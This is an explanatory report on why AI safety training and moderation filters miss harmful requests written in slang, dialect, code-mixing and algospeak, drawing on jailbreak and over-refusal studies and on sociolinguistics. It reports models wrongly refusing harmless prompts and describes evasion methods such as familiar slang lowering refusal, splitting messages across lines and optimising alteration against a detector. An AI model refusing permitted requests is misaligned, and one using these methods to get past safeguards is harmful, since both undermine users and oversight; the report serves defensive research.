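# Where and why AI safety training fails on slang, argot and dialect

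## How chat models learn to refuse, and what slang, dialect and argot are

Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that answer written requests in conversation. Developers train them to refuse requests for information that would help someone do serious harm, such as instructions for building a weapon, and to answer the rest. The examples that teach refusal are mostly in standard English, but people also write to the models in regional dialects, in the slang of their age group, in two languages at once, and sometimes in argot, which is wording that a group invented so that outsiders would not follow it. Researchers have tested whether models still refuse harmful requests written in these ways. The results are mixed and depend on the model, the wording and how the researchers count failures.

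### From raw text to a model that refuses

Developers build a chat model in stages. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls the result a base model. Most companies publish little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI released everything used to build its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web text on that scale includes slang and dialect, whether or not anyone chose to include them.

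A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or five more questions. The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, shows the model prompts paired with replies to imitate. For a prompt x and a reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the quantity

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the prompt and the reply so far. Lowering the loss makes the example reply more probable. To teach refusal, developers mix harmful prompts with refusals as their replies into the ordinary examples. It takes few of them: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a share of about 5% was often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. The Olmo 3 figures are similar. Of the 2,268,468 fine-tuning prompts for one of the models,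 89,642, or about 4%, came from three safety collections. Another 98,597 came from a multilingual collection, which Ettinger and colleagues added for chat and basic multilingual ability rather than for safety.

The formula has no term for harm, so the model has to learn from the examples which features of a prompt go with a refusal. Such a feature can be a particular word or a formal tone just as well as the intent behind the request. This can lead to mismatched generalisation, in which a model can interpret a kind of input that its safety training did not cover.

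The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often models refuse harmless questions that look dangerous. A typical training refusal combines a refusal statement ("That's not something I can provide guidance on") with a reason. When *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced the stock statement with 15 different phrasings, the trained models answered more of these harmless questions. Models trained on the reason alone answered even more.

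After fine-tuning a model on examples, developers fine-tune it on preferences, which *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes as bringing the model's outputs into line with what people prefer. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. For a harmful prompt, the preferred reply is a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a first attempt that used refusals written by people. The model gave these refusals a low probability, and training it towards them made it refuse too often and forget other skills, so the developers had the model write its own refusals instead.

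Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared models before and after these later stages. Multilingual prompts designed to provoke harmful replies succeeded 19.8% of the time with the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 0.8% of the time with the finished chat version. For Apertus, an open Swiss model, the rate fell from 12.2% to 0.7%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.1% to 4.6% for Llama and from 2.1% to 82.6% for Apertus. The stages are not perfectly separate, though. With the base version of a newer Apertus model, the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies succeeded only 0.4% of the time, perhaps because developers now mix instructions and replies into the end of pretraining, as Ettinger and colleagues did.

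From here on, "safety training" means this later training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Little of it covers languages other than English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 300 publications and counted 118 English-only safety papers for 2024, against 35 that dealt with any other language. They also looked at 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published a report. Of these models, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and testing in several languages. These counts don't distinguish between varieties of English. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so they are unlikely to have recorded which variety of English it was.

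Many products add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) distinguishes guards that read the prompt before the chat model sees it from guards that read the prompt together with the finished reply. With the reply to read as well, the same classifier may catch a request it had passed on the prompt alone. This could matter for slang, since a chat model that understands a slang request may well answer it in plain words. According to *Exstill* (2026), the large developers now use guards in tiers. At Anthropic, a probe that takes little compute screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, and passes what it flags to a stronger classifier. At OpenAI, a fast topic classifier passes conversations about biological misuse to a reasoning model. Some guard models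 cover many languages, in one case 119, but their multilingual data rely substantially on machine translations of English safety data (*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026), which are a poor source of street slang.

### Ordinary speech and wording meant to conceal

Linguists do not use the terms for informal and in-group language consistently. The table fixes one meaning for each.

| Term | Meaning | Harmless example |
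|---|---|---|
| Dialect | A variety of a language with its own grammar, sounds and vocabulary | African American English "she be working": she works regularly |
| Register | A way of speaking or writing that belongs to a situation or group | "The lessee shall" in a contract, "gg" (good game) in game chat |
| Slang | Informal vocabulary that marks membership of a group or generation | British "knackered": exhausted |
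| Argot | An in-group vocabulary that also keeps outsiders from understanding | "Bona" (good) in Polari, once common among gay men in Britain |
| Algospeak | Substitute wording that people adopt to avoid real or imagined automated moderation | "Panini" for "pandemic" on social media |
| Code-mixing | The use of two or more languages within one sentence or message | "Vamos a la store after lunch" |

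Dialect, register, slang and code-mixing are ordinary speech. Someone who writes "she be working" is following the grammar of a dialect and hiding nothing. Argot and algospeak do conceal meaning, but from different audiences. People use argot to keep outsiders from understanding them, and algospeak to avoid detection by software while still being understood by other people. Concealment is weak evidence of bad intent. Polari protected men whom the law would have punished, and a person who writes "panini" for "pandemic" may simply want a video about lockdown to stay online. Someone who wants help with a crime may also use slang without trying to conceal anything, because that is how they talk.

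Any of the six terms can involve nonstandard spelling. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) points out that sociolinguists treat such spellings as variation rather than error, and that this variation can express group identity, represent a dialect or help a writer avoid censorship. People stretch "wow" for emphasis and write "cl0sed" for "closed". Many Arabic speakers routinely type Arabic in Latin characters. Converting text to standard spelling before it reaches a model would undo some disguises, but it would also remove traces of dialect. Sperduti and Moreo also doubt that there is always a single standard form to convert to ("labor" and "labour" are both correct).

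### Three kinds of failure

Most of the research measures how often models fail by giving harmful help. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that get real help; papers also call it the attack success rate, the fulfilment rate or the harmful response rate. Because there can be hundreds of thousands of replies to grade, researchers usually have another model decide what counts as help, and the choice of judge can change the result. Neuwinger and colleagues had two more models grade a sample of 5,000 replies. On harmful prompts, these agreed with the original judge 71% and 74% of the time. For one Apertus model, translating the prompts out of English raised the compliance rate by 4.1 percentage points according to the original judge but lowered it by 1.6 points according to one of the others. A gap of a few points between standard English and another variety is therefore weak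 evidence until a second judge confirms it.

A system can also miss harm when nobody is asking it for help. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who has taken on Western values. A moderation system that interprets the word only as the fruit will let the insult through. A chat model can make the same mistake and reply casually when a user describes a danger in slang. These failures usually happen because the system misunderstands the language, whereas a model has to understand a harmful request to help with it.

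A wrongful refusal is a refusal or evasive reply to a harmless request. The equivalent error in a guard model is a false flag on harmless speech, which is a particular concern for dialect speakers. Yong and colleagues mention a Chinese vulgarity that is also used to praise remarkable talent, and a filter that reacts to the word alone will block the compliment. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) examines small open chat models that also refuse harmless requests because of one word. Replacing the word most likely to trigger refusal made the models refuse fewer harmless prompts but also fewer harmful ones, though their replies became only slightly more harmful. In *TukaBench* (2026), a test in English and several African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the other languages. Measured rates of wrongful refusal may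 be too high, because test writers and readers disagree about what is harmless. Experts who checked the data of Neuwinger and colleagues endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

### When understanding raises the risk

A model gives harmful help only if several things happen together, and it is useful to separate them:

chance of harmful help = chance that the model understands the request × chance that it does not refuse, once it has understood × chance that its answer is usable

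The product is exact if a model never gives usable help with a request it has not understood, which is close enough to true for most purposes. A deployed system needs one more factor, the chance that the guard model lets the exchange pass. Usability is a separate factor because a model can comply with a request and still give a useless reply. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, the judge therefore records whether the model refused, then scores how convincing and how specific the reply was, each from 1 to 5. When in doubt, the judge must choose the higher score, which favours finding harm.

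The next table illustrates how the product behaves, using invented figures for one harmful request worded three ways.

| Wording (invented numbers) | Understands | Does not refuse, once understood | Answer usable | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.9% |
| Familiar slang | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 12.2% |
| Brand-new slang | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 3.0% |

Models give harmful help most often when the request is in familiar slang. The model read plenty of this slang in pretraining and understands it nearly as well as standard English, but it has seen few refusals of requests written that way. Brand-new slang is safer only because the model seldom knows what the user wants. If a later version had read more recent text and understood the new slang 60% of the time, with the other two numbers unchanged, harmful help would rise from 3% to 18% even though the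 safety training was no weaker.

These results depend mostly on the middle column. If the model refused requests in familiar slang as reliably as those in standard English, the 0.15 would become 0.02 and harmful help would fall to 1.6%, slightly below the figure for standard English. With these numbers, slang becomes the riskier wording once the model fails to refuse about 2.3% of the slang requests it understands. A small loss of refusal is therefore enough to make slang riskier, but some loss is necessary, and whether it occurs has to be measured for each model and each variety.

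Models can comply with more harmful requests even when they understand requests less well. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models on spoken requests that switch between languages. Compared with requests in one language, the share of harmless requests that the models answered fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, and off-topic replies to harmless requests rose from 4.6% to 16.7%, so the models understood less. Yet the compliance rate on harmful requests rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. If either harmless-request figure is used as a rough measure of understanding, the other two factors, usability and failure to refuse, must together have grown by about half. Usability is unlikely to have improved when the input got harder, so weaker refusal is the probable cause.

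A model can give fewer harmful answers without refusing more often. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that four small and mid-sized models gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% of the time in four languages with less training data. The share of refusals stayed near 25%, while failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. *AfriGuard* (2026) calls this pattern "incidental non-assistance". Understanding is also hard to measure. The same four models could recover the goal of a request in only 10% to 48% of cases, depending on the language, which is less often than they gave harmful answers. Either the recovery test was too strict, or a model can act on a request that it cannot restate.

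*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) recommends publishing a comprehension rate with every refusal rate, because low measured harm in Yoruba was often a sign that a model had not understood the prompt. Three models in its tests refused no Yoruba prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, understood English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba well and had a low compliance rate in all three.

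## How in-group vocabularies form, spread and expire

A model can learn a slang word only if people wrote it often enough before the training data cutoff. That depends on when a group began using the word, how widely it spread and how long it stayed in use. Linguists studied these questions long before chat models existed, first in the speech of thieves and prisoners and later in online forums.

### New words for old

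The classic account of such vocabularies is *Anti-Languages* (1976) by the linguist M. A. K. Halliday, which looks at groups that live inside a society as a conscious alternative to it. Halliday called such a group an anti-society and its way of speaking an anti-language. His cases were the vagabonds of Elizabethan England, the underworld of Calcutta, and the inmates of Polish prisons and reform schools.

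In its simplest form, an anti-language keeps the grammar of the surrounding language but replaces some of the words. Halliday calls this relexicalisation. It is usually partial, and the new words are concentrated in the areas where the group's life differs most from other people's. Criminals, for example, rename crimes, tools, victims, police and punishments.

These groups also coin far more words than they need to tell things apart, which Halliday calls overlexicalisation. Bhaktiprasad Mallik, who documented the Calcutta underworld, listed 41 words for the police and 21 for a bomb. A few named particular types, but most were synonyms by ordinary standards, and speakers chose among them to express an attitude or show off.

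Halliday argued more broadly that an anti-language sustains an alternative social reality. Polish inmates sorted themselves into "people" and "suckers", with finer grades within each, and had their own speech, *grypserka*. An inmate could sink to sucker by breaking the rules of a verbal contest, selling the language to the police or refusing to learn it. The prison did not recognise these ranks, which existed because inmates talked and acted as if they did. Drawing on the sociologist Adam Podgórecki, Halliday argued that the ranks gave prisoners back the standing and identity that the prison had taken away. Halliday admitted that the evidence for this was thin. Most of it was "on the level of travelers' tales", usually word lists that outsiders had collected.

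Speakers of thieves' cant, the language of the Elizabethan underworld, gave old words new senses and joined them into phrases. A "prigger of prancers" was a horse thief. In the "lifting law", the theft of packages, the "lift" took the package and handed it to the "marker", and the "santer" waited outside to carry it off. Cant had more than 20 names for kinds of vagabond. Outsiders learned it from pamphlets such as Thomas Harman's of 1567, which included a glossary for respectable readers. Later writers, including Thomas Dekker, copied Harman's words for decades, so printed cant probably drifted from what thieves actually said. Some cant entered ordinary English, including Harman's "bouse", meaning drink, which is now "booze".

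Polari, which gay men in Britain shared with sailors, actors and fairground workers, drew on Romani, Yiddish, rhyming slang and words spelled backwards, such as "riah" for "hair". "Omi" (man) comes from Italian or a closely related Mediterranean trade language. In the 1960s, two characters in the BBC radio comedy *Round the Horne* spoke Polari, and an audience of millions learned to follow some of it. Polari faded soon after Parliament legalised sex between men in private in England and Wales in 1967. It is hard to say how much the loss of secrecy contributed, because gay men also had less need of a code by then, and some activists of the 1970s disliked Polari as a stereotype.

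French speakers make verlan words by reversing syllables, and the name itself reverses "l'envers" (the other way round). "Femme" (woman) becomes "meuf" and "louche" (shady) becomes "chelou". Young people in the suburbs of Paris made verlan popular in the 1970s and 1980s, and films and rap spread it to the rest of France. "Arabe" became "beur", which journalists picked up and dictionaries then listed. Speakers reversed it again, to "rebeu". Verlan is still in use although almost any French person can follow the common words, so it can't be surviving as a secret code.

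### Secrecy, belonging and play

Outsiders often recognise a way of speaking well before they can use it. They do so through what the linguistic anthropologist Asif Agha calls enregisterment, in which people come to hear a set of forms as belonging together and as typical of a certain kind of speaker. His main example is the prestige accent of British English. Readers all over Britain learned from pronouncing dictionaries, etiquette books, novels and cheap magazines to hear it as the speech of an educated person, though only a small minority ever spoke it. Listeners to *Round the Horne* similarly learned what sort of man was supposed to use Polari, even if they knew only a handful of its words.

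In the 1980s, the sociolinguist Penelope Eckert studied the same thing from inside a group, through fieldwork at a high school near Detroit. Pupils there divided themselves into "jocks", who built their lives around the school, and "burnouts", who looked to the city and its jobs. Burnouts used more of the newer city vowels. Nobody needed those vowels to be understood, but they showed which group a pupil belonged to. Eckert later argued that a single form has a range of related social meanings, and that listeners use the speaker and the situation to decide which one applies. For example, a crisp "t" at the end of "what" may sound educated from a teacher and annoyed from a parent.

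Mallik asked 400 members of the Calcutta underworld why they used their special language. Of the 385 who replied, 158 (41%) named secrecy, 132 (34%) named expressive force or verbal art, and 26 didn't know. Halliday accepted that secrecy was useful, because thieves must be able to talk in front of their victim, but he doubted it was the main reason such languages exist. Mallik's survey can't show whether he was right, since people may not know how their own vocabulary arose. The 41 words for the police are some evidence for Halliday's view, because one word would have been enough for secrecy and the rest look more like play and competition. However, a group that wants to keep outsiders guessing also has a reason to keep replacing its words.

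How long an in-group word lasts depends partly on why people use it. A word that people use only to hide something loses its purpose once outsiders understand it or, in the case of algospeak, once moderation software detects it. A word that people use mainly to show that they belong can last for decades after outsiders learn what it means, as much of verlan has. It is more likely to go out of fashion when outsiders such as parents or advertisers start using it.

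### How members pick up a group's words

Online forums keep dated records of who wrote what, so researchers can watch a vocabulary change. In *No Country for Old Members* (2013), Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied two beer-review sites, each more than ten years old and with several thousand contributors. According to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a post on the lexicographer Adam Kilgarriff's blog, the researchers traced the rise and fall of expressions that recurred on each site and compared them with each member's wording from first post to last. For instance, members describing a beer's smell could write "aroma" or just "S", and the usual choice could change over time.

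Newcomers first learned the site's language, then began to coin expressions and quickly adopted other people's. About a third of the way through their time on the site, whether they stayed for one year or ten, they typically stopped taking up new words, while the site's language kept changing.

*Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, also notes that the point at which members stop adapting depends on how long they end up staying. This is odd, because members can't know in advance how long they will stay. The pattern could arise because people who are losing interest in a site stop picking up its new words, or because falling behind makes the site less enjoyable. *The Status Gradient of Trends in Social Media* (2016) applied a similar method to words that suddenly surge in popularity. In many communities, members used more of these words early in their time there and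 fewer towards the end, but other communities showed different patterns.

Forum age also differs from real age. McGill University's *Analysis of more than a century's worth of political speeches challenges theory* (2025) reports that speakers of all ages take part in changes to a word's meaning. Older speakers might adopt the new use two or three years later than younger colleagues, and in some cases they adopted it first. Political speeches are more formal than forum posts, so slang may behave differently. Still, a word's meaning can evidently change within a few years, without a new generation of speakers.

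### How words travel

New words can spread unevenly across regions, even online. In *Diffusion of Lexical Change in Social Media*, Eisenstein, O'Connor and colleagues (2012) studied 107 million Twitter messages sent from 2.7 million accounts between 2009 and 2012. They used the coordinates attached to each message to assign users to the 200 largest metropolitan areas of the United States, then followed 2,603 words whose frequency had changed over the period. Many of these words were strongly regional. "Ikr" (I know, right?) was six times as frequent around Detroit as in the country as a whole, and "suttin" (something) was five times as frequent in New York City.

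Raw counts would have misled them, because Twitter released a varying sample of messages and people in some cities post more than in others. They therefore estimated a local popularity η for each word w in each city r and week t, after allowing for the word's national popularity and for how much the city's users wrote. They then modelled how popularity moves between cities:

η(w, r, t) = Σ a(r′, r) × η(w, r′, t − 1) + noise

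The sum runs over all cities r′. The number a(r′, r) measures how well a word's popularity in city r′ one week predicts its popularity in city r the next. It can differ by direction, so popularity in one city can predict popularity in another without the reverse being true. Of the 39,800 possible directed links between cities, 510 had values reliably above zero.

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the linked pairs with randomly chosen ones. Cities closer together were more likely to be linked, and larger cities tended to lead smaller ones. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago together had 40 outgoing links and 15 incoming. But the strongest predictor of a link was similarity in the share of African American residents. Washington and New Orleans were linked despite the distance between them, and so were Los Angeles and Miami, which both have large Hispanic populations. A classifier using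 only distance and population could tell linked from unlinked pairs 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding demographic data raised this to 74.4%.

The method shows that a word's popularity in one city predicts its popularity in another, but not that people in one city copied the word from the other. The demographic figures also describe whole cities rather than the people who tweeted. Even so, the result is evidence against a single internet slang. A new word can be common among Black speakers in several distant cities and almost unknown to their neighbours. Anyone who collects examples of slang from one social circle, such as the people who write safety training data, will miss much of the slang that other groups are using at the same time.

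### Which words survive

In *Analyzing Lexical Emergence in Modern American English Online* (2016), Grieve, Nini and Guo note that only a small percentage of new words ever reach dictionaries and the written standard, usually after a considerable time. In *Making "fetch" happen* (2017), Stewart and Eisenstein studied what separates the words that catch on from those that fade, using 1.6 billion Reddit comments from June 2013 to May 2016. Among the 100,000 most frequent words, they found 1,120 nonstandard words that were growing in use, such as "tbh" (to be honest), and 530 that had grown and then declined, such as "wot" (what). They counted a word as nonstandard if it could not plausibly appear in a newspaper article.

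One possibility was that words succeed when many people in many places use them. Stewart and Eisenstein measured this by comparing the number of users, discussion threads and sub-forums in which a word appeared with the number to be expected from its frequency. The other possibility was that words succeed when they fit into many kinds of sentence. For this they counted the different three-word sequences that contained the word. In "that's cool af haha", the intensifier "af" occurs in three: "that's cool af", "cool af haha", and "af haha" followed by the end of the sentence. Frequent words naturally occur in more sequences, so the final measure was

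linguistic dissemination = log(observed sequences) − log(sequences expected at that frequency)

A word scores high if it is more flexible than other words of the same frequency. In its first three months, "kinda" had a much higher score relative to its frequency than "sorta", which means nearly the same thing. Use of "kinda" kept growing, while use of "sorta" declined.

Flexibility was the better predictor of a word's success. In samples split evenly between growing and declining words, with frequency and social spread held constant, the chance of being a growing word was less than 40% for the least flexible tenth and nearly 70% for the most flexible tenth. Flexible words also took longer to start declining. Spread across sub-forums helped somewhat, and spread across users and threads helped less.

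The effect is modest: among the growing words, flexibility explained 1.3% of the variation in growth over two years, while starting frequency explained 21.4%. Social structure, which these counts don't capture, may also matter. *The structure of online social networks modulates the rate of lexical change* (2021) followed more than 80,000 new words in 4,420 online communities and found that the pattern of ties between members affected which words a community kept. The Reddit sample also excludes words outside the 100,000 most frequent, so it would miss a code that only a few dozen people share.

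How people formed a word seems to have mattered too. Respellings such as "rekd" (wrecked) made up 7% of the growing words and 20% of the declining ones, although Stewart and Eisenstein describe the mix of word types in the two groups as similar. In the sample, 57% of respellings were in decline, compared with 21% of clippings (shortened words) and 23% of compounds. This only hints that new spellings expire faster than new words, because the researchers did not test the difference and chose the two groups by different criteria.

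Children's slang draws on some of the same methods. *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang* (Ishita and Mamidi, 2025) compares the slang of Generation Alpha, defined as people born between 2010 and 2024, with that of the two generations before, and identifies three patterns. Speakers compress words heavily, as when "charisma" becomes "rizz". They give existing words new meanings from games, memes and other online culture, so that someone who is "cooked" is in serious trouble. They also move words from one part of speech to another, as when the noun "rizz" becomes a verb in "rizz up", to charm someone. These methods are old (English speakers shortened "mobile vulgus" to "mob" in the 17th century), but the meaning may now depend more on a particular game or video. Ishita and Mamidi also tested four AI translation systems on more than 100 slang terms, and most of the errors came from missing cultural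 context.

### One form, several meanings

When a group gives an existing word a new meaning, the word's form doesn't show the change, whereas a respelling or an invented word looks unfamiliar. Eisenstein and colleagues found an example in "ion", which some Twitter users write for "I don't", as in "ion even care". In a random sample of 300 occurrences from their messages, "ion" meant "I don't" in 294 and the charged particle in two, whereas in chemistry textbooks it would nearly always mean the particle.

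| Form | Meaning in one setting | Meaning in another |
|---|---|---|
| ion | Charged particle, in chemistry | "I don't", in tweets, especially from the American Southeast |
| atty | Attorney, in legal notes | Atomiser, on Reddit |
| S | South, on a map | Smell, on a beer-review site |
| cooked | Prepared with heat, in a recipe | In serious trouble, in recent youth slang |

The probability that a form f has the meaning m therefore depends on the group g using it and the year t, written P(m | f, g, t). A word list that stores one meaning per form does not account for g or t, so it is right only where the stored meaning is the usual one. A list with the dictionary meaning of "ion" would have been wrong for about 98% of the sampled tweets, and one with the Twitter meaning would be wrong in a chemistry class.

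Language models use the surrounding words rather than such a list, so they can easily tell "ion even care" from a sentence about sodium. Context helps less when a sense is too recent to appear often in the training data. A developer can update a model or a list, but by the time a word is common enough for outsiders to notice, some of the people who first used it may have stopped.

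## How content moderation produces new wording

Thieves and teenagers change their words mostly because of other people, but moderation software gives social media users another reason to do so. Since about 2021, users have called the resulting wording "algospeak", a blend of "algorithm" and "-speak". In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation.

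### The cycle

New wording usually comes about in five steps:

1. A platform removes posts that contain a certain word, or hides them from search.
2. Users notice and guess at the rule, often from a handful of cases.
3. Someone tries a substitute. If the post stays up, others copy it.
4. The substitute becomes common enough for the platform to notice, and the platform blocks it as well.
5. Users move on to another substitute.

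Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed TikTok creators about their use of algospeak for *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*. In June 2022 they compiled 70 algospeak terms from news articles and posts, searched TikTok for each one, and messaged 198 people whose videos used them. The 19 who agreed to an interview had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers and made videos on topics including sex education, books, pole dancing and LGBTQ+ life.

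Many of the creators had worked out TikTok's rules by trial and error or by watching others. One had named a sex toy in a video, found that TikTok had deleted the sound, and concluded that the company kept a private list of banned words. Several used substitutes in both the caption and the on-screen text as a precaution, and one whispered certain words in case software was monitoring the audio. But a creator who discussed abortion openly was surprised that others thought they needed a code for it. TikTok has called such fears misplaced.

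One of the creators, a sex educator, said that TikTok's software had started to recognise a popular respelling of "sex", and another guessed that algospeak worked about 90% of the time. Klug told a reporter in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that "the platform learns" and people move to new codes, images or gestures.

These interviews record only what creators believed, since none of them could see how TikTok's system worked and a video can lose viewers for many reasons. The researchers had also looked for people who already used algospeak, so the sample is weak evidence of how common it is. Their search also found some direct evidence of blocking. Three of the 70 terms brought up no videos, only a reminder of TikTok's rules or the number of a crisis line.

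Most of the subjects the creators discussed were allowed under the rules. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist at the University of Illinois, calls this sort of wording "linguistic self-censorship" and argues that TikTok's moderation falls hardest on people who are already marginalised.

### Word lists and learned classifiers

The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any message that contains a listed word. It fails as soon as someone changes a letter, because the new spelling isn't on the list. It also blocks harmless uses of listed words. One of the TikTok creators said that an educational video about sexual assault was taken down because it contained the word "harassment", but that videos on the topic stayed up if the creator partly censored the word. A platform can add more words or match similar spellings, but the filter will then catch more harmless words.

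A learned classifier estimates how likely a message is to be harmful, based on examples that people have labelled. It can catch a spelling that nobody listed and take the surrounding words into account. But it may learn the wrong features from its examples, and those features may disappear from later messages.

Both problems may have affected a classifier that Wong (2025), in *Stronger Together*, trained to monitor hate speech in New Zealand. Wong trained it on about 25,000 tweets that other researchers had found by searching for terms from a hate speech database. The first version found no hate speech in a sample of 10,000 New Zealand tweets a month from 2018 to 2023. Wong first trained a second version on ordinary New Zealand tweets. It classified 90% of its test examples correctly and flagged some tweets in the sample as hate speech, but the words that triggered these flags included "digger"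 and "staggering", which share sequences of letters with slurs.

The classifier relied on slurs, and Wong suggests that platforms had already removed many posts containing them. If so, moderation can make a classifier less useful by removing the wording it was trained to find. Wong had no hand-labelled New Zealand tweets to check this against, and the examples may instead have been a poor fit for New Zealand.

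### Eating-disorder hashtags on Instagram

In 2012, Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied the aftermath in *Thyghgapp* (2016). They collected 6.5 million posts made between January 2011 and November 2014, excluding those with tags about recovery. Among the 200 most popular tags, they found 17 that Instagram had banned or put behind a warning. Users had produced 672 altered spellings of these, about 40 for each tag.

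According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), posts under the altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. The people in most distress may have been the most determined to follow the new tags, so the difference does not show that the ban made anyone more ill. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing anyone who selects one links to organisations that offer help.

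*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the altered spellings would have appeared without a ban by comparing Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted the tags. Of the about 2.4 million Instagram posts that contained one of the 17 original tags or an altered version, 51.9% had an altered one, compared with 15.0% in a sample of 4,043 tweets. The average share on Instagram was 13.1 percentage points higher after the ban than before, while Twitter showed no significant change.

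This is good evidence that the ban caused much of the respelling. The 15% on Twitter roughly shows how much people vary these tags anyway, through typing errors or for style. The size of the gap is less certain, because the two sites had somewhat different users and the researchers could not search Instagram for the banned tags directly, so their collection may contain too many altered ones.

Stewart and colleagues also measured how far each spelling had moved from the original, using edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one form into the other. The distance from "recipe" to "resipee" is 2. On Instagram, tags at distances of 3 and 4 became more common over time. On Twitter, only 23 of the 608 tweets with an altered tag had one at a distance greater than 1. But a large distance doesn't always make a tag hard to read, since some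 of the most distant ones only repeated a letter or added digits.

Members in their first ten weeks used more altered spellings than longer-standing members, particularly if they went on to stay for at least ten weeks. Over time they returned to standard spellings, while the next newcomers altered the spellings further. On the beer-review sites, though, long-standing members had kept their early habits. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag as their own. Some may have been returning users whose earlier accounts Instagram had closed and who were now taking more care. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the differences between groups were small. Members who stayed for at least ten weeks were only about 4% more likely to use an altered tag than those who left sooner.

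### Rewording after a masked message on Roblox

The respelling on Instagram developed over years, but respelling can take seconds in a live chat. Roblox, a gaming platform with many child users, replaces forbidden parts of chat messages with hash signs, so players immediately see what the filter caught.

Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded the public chat of four popular games and converted the recordings to text, which gave them 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 players. Roblox had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%. To find out what players did after Roblox masked their messages, Kaushik and Hasan read 12,612 messages from 94 players who each had at least seven masked messages, stopping when they found no new kinds of rewording.

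Players in the sample tried to get around moderation in six ways. They split a message over several lines, rephrased it, respelled a word, swapped letters for similar-looking characters, used an abbreviation or other stand-in, or tried one version after another to see which would pass. Splitting a message was the most common method. It can defeat both word lists and classifiers if they judge each line separately, because no single line contains the whole meaning.

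Roblox's filter sometimes masked whole phrases, so it is evidently more than a word list. Kaushik and Hasan recommend combining frequently updated lists, for popular slang and respellings, with language models, for harder problems such as grooming. They also recommend that the filter judge stretches of conversation. Judging conversations for everyone would take too much computing power, so they propose reserving it for players whose messages Roblox has masked repeatedly.

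The study gives no success rates, and it can't show how many players try to get around the filter, because it included only those who had set it off often. Some of the odd spellings that follow a masked message may also be accidental rather than attempts at evasion, since many Roblox players are children who misspell words anyway.

The researchers also found grooming, threats and bullying that Roblox had not masked, but it is unclear how much. They used a language model to flag suspicious conversations. In a labelled test, only 31% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe, and it missed 29% of the unsafe ones.

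### The trade-off between legibility and detection

Someone who alters a message more heavily may get it past a filter but lose some of its readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, put this into mathematical terms. Let d be the amount of alteration, for instance the number of changed words. U(d) is the share of the intended readers who understand the message, and D(d) is the probability that a detector flags it. The best amount of alteration for the writer is the d that maximises

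U(d) × (1 − D(d))

This is the share of readers whom the message both reaches and makes sense to, assuming that a version which is hard for readers is not also especially likely to escape the detector. Fillies and colleagues expect understanding to fall along an S-shaped curve:

U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here α sets how steeply understanding falls, and β is the amount of alteration at which half the readers no longer understand the text. β is larger when readers share more background. A text's "individual majority understandable modulation" is the lowest d at which fewer than half the readers understand it. The "majority understandable modulation" is the average of this value over many texts.

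The following invented figures apply the formula to one detector and two audiences.

| Words changed | Detector flags it | General public understands | Public reached | In-group understands | In-group reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 18% | 98% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 35% | 96% | 48% |
| 3 | 25% | 35% | 26% | 92% | 69% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 90% | 81% |

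A writer addressing the public does best to change two of the four words. Changing a third would evade the detector more often, but too many readers would not understand the message. All four can be changed when the writer is addressing the in-group.

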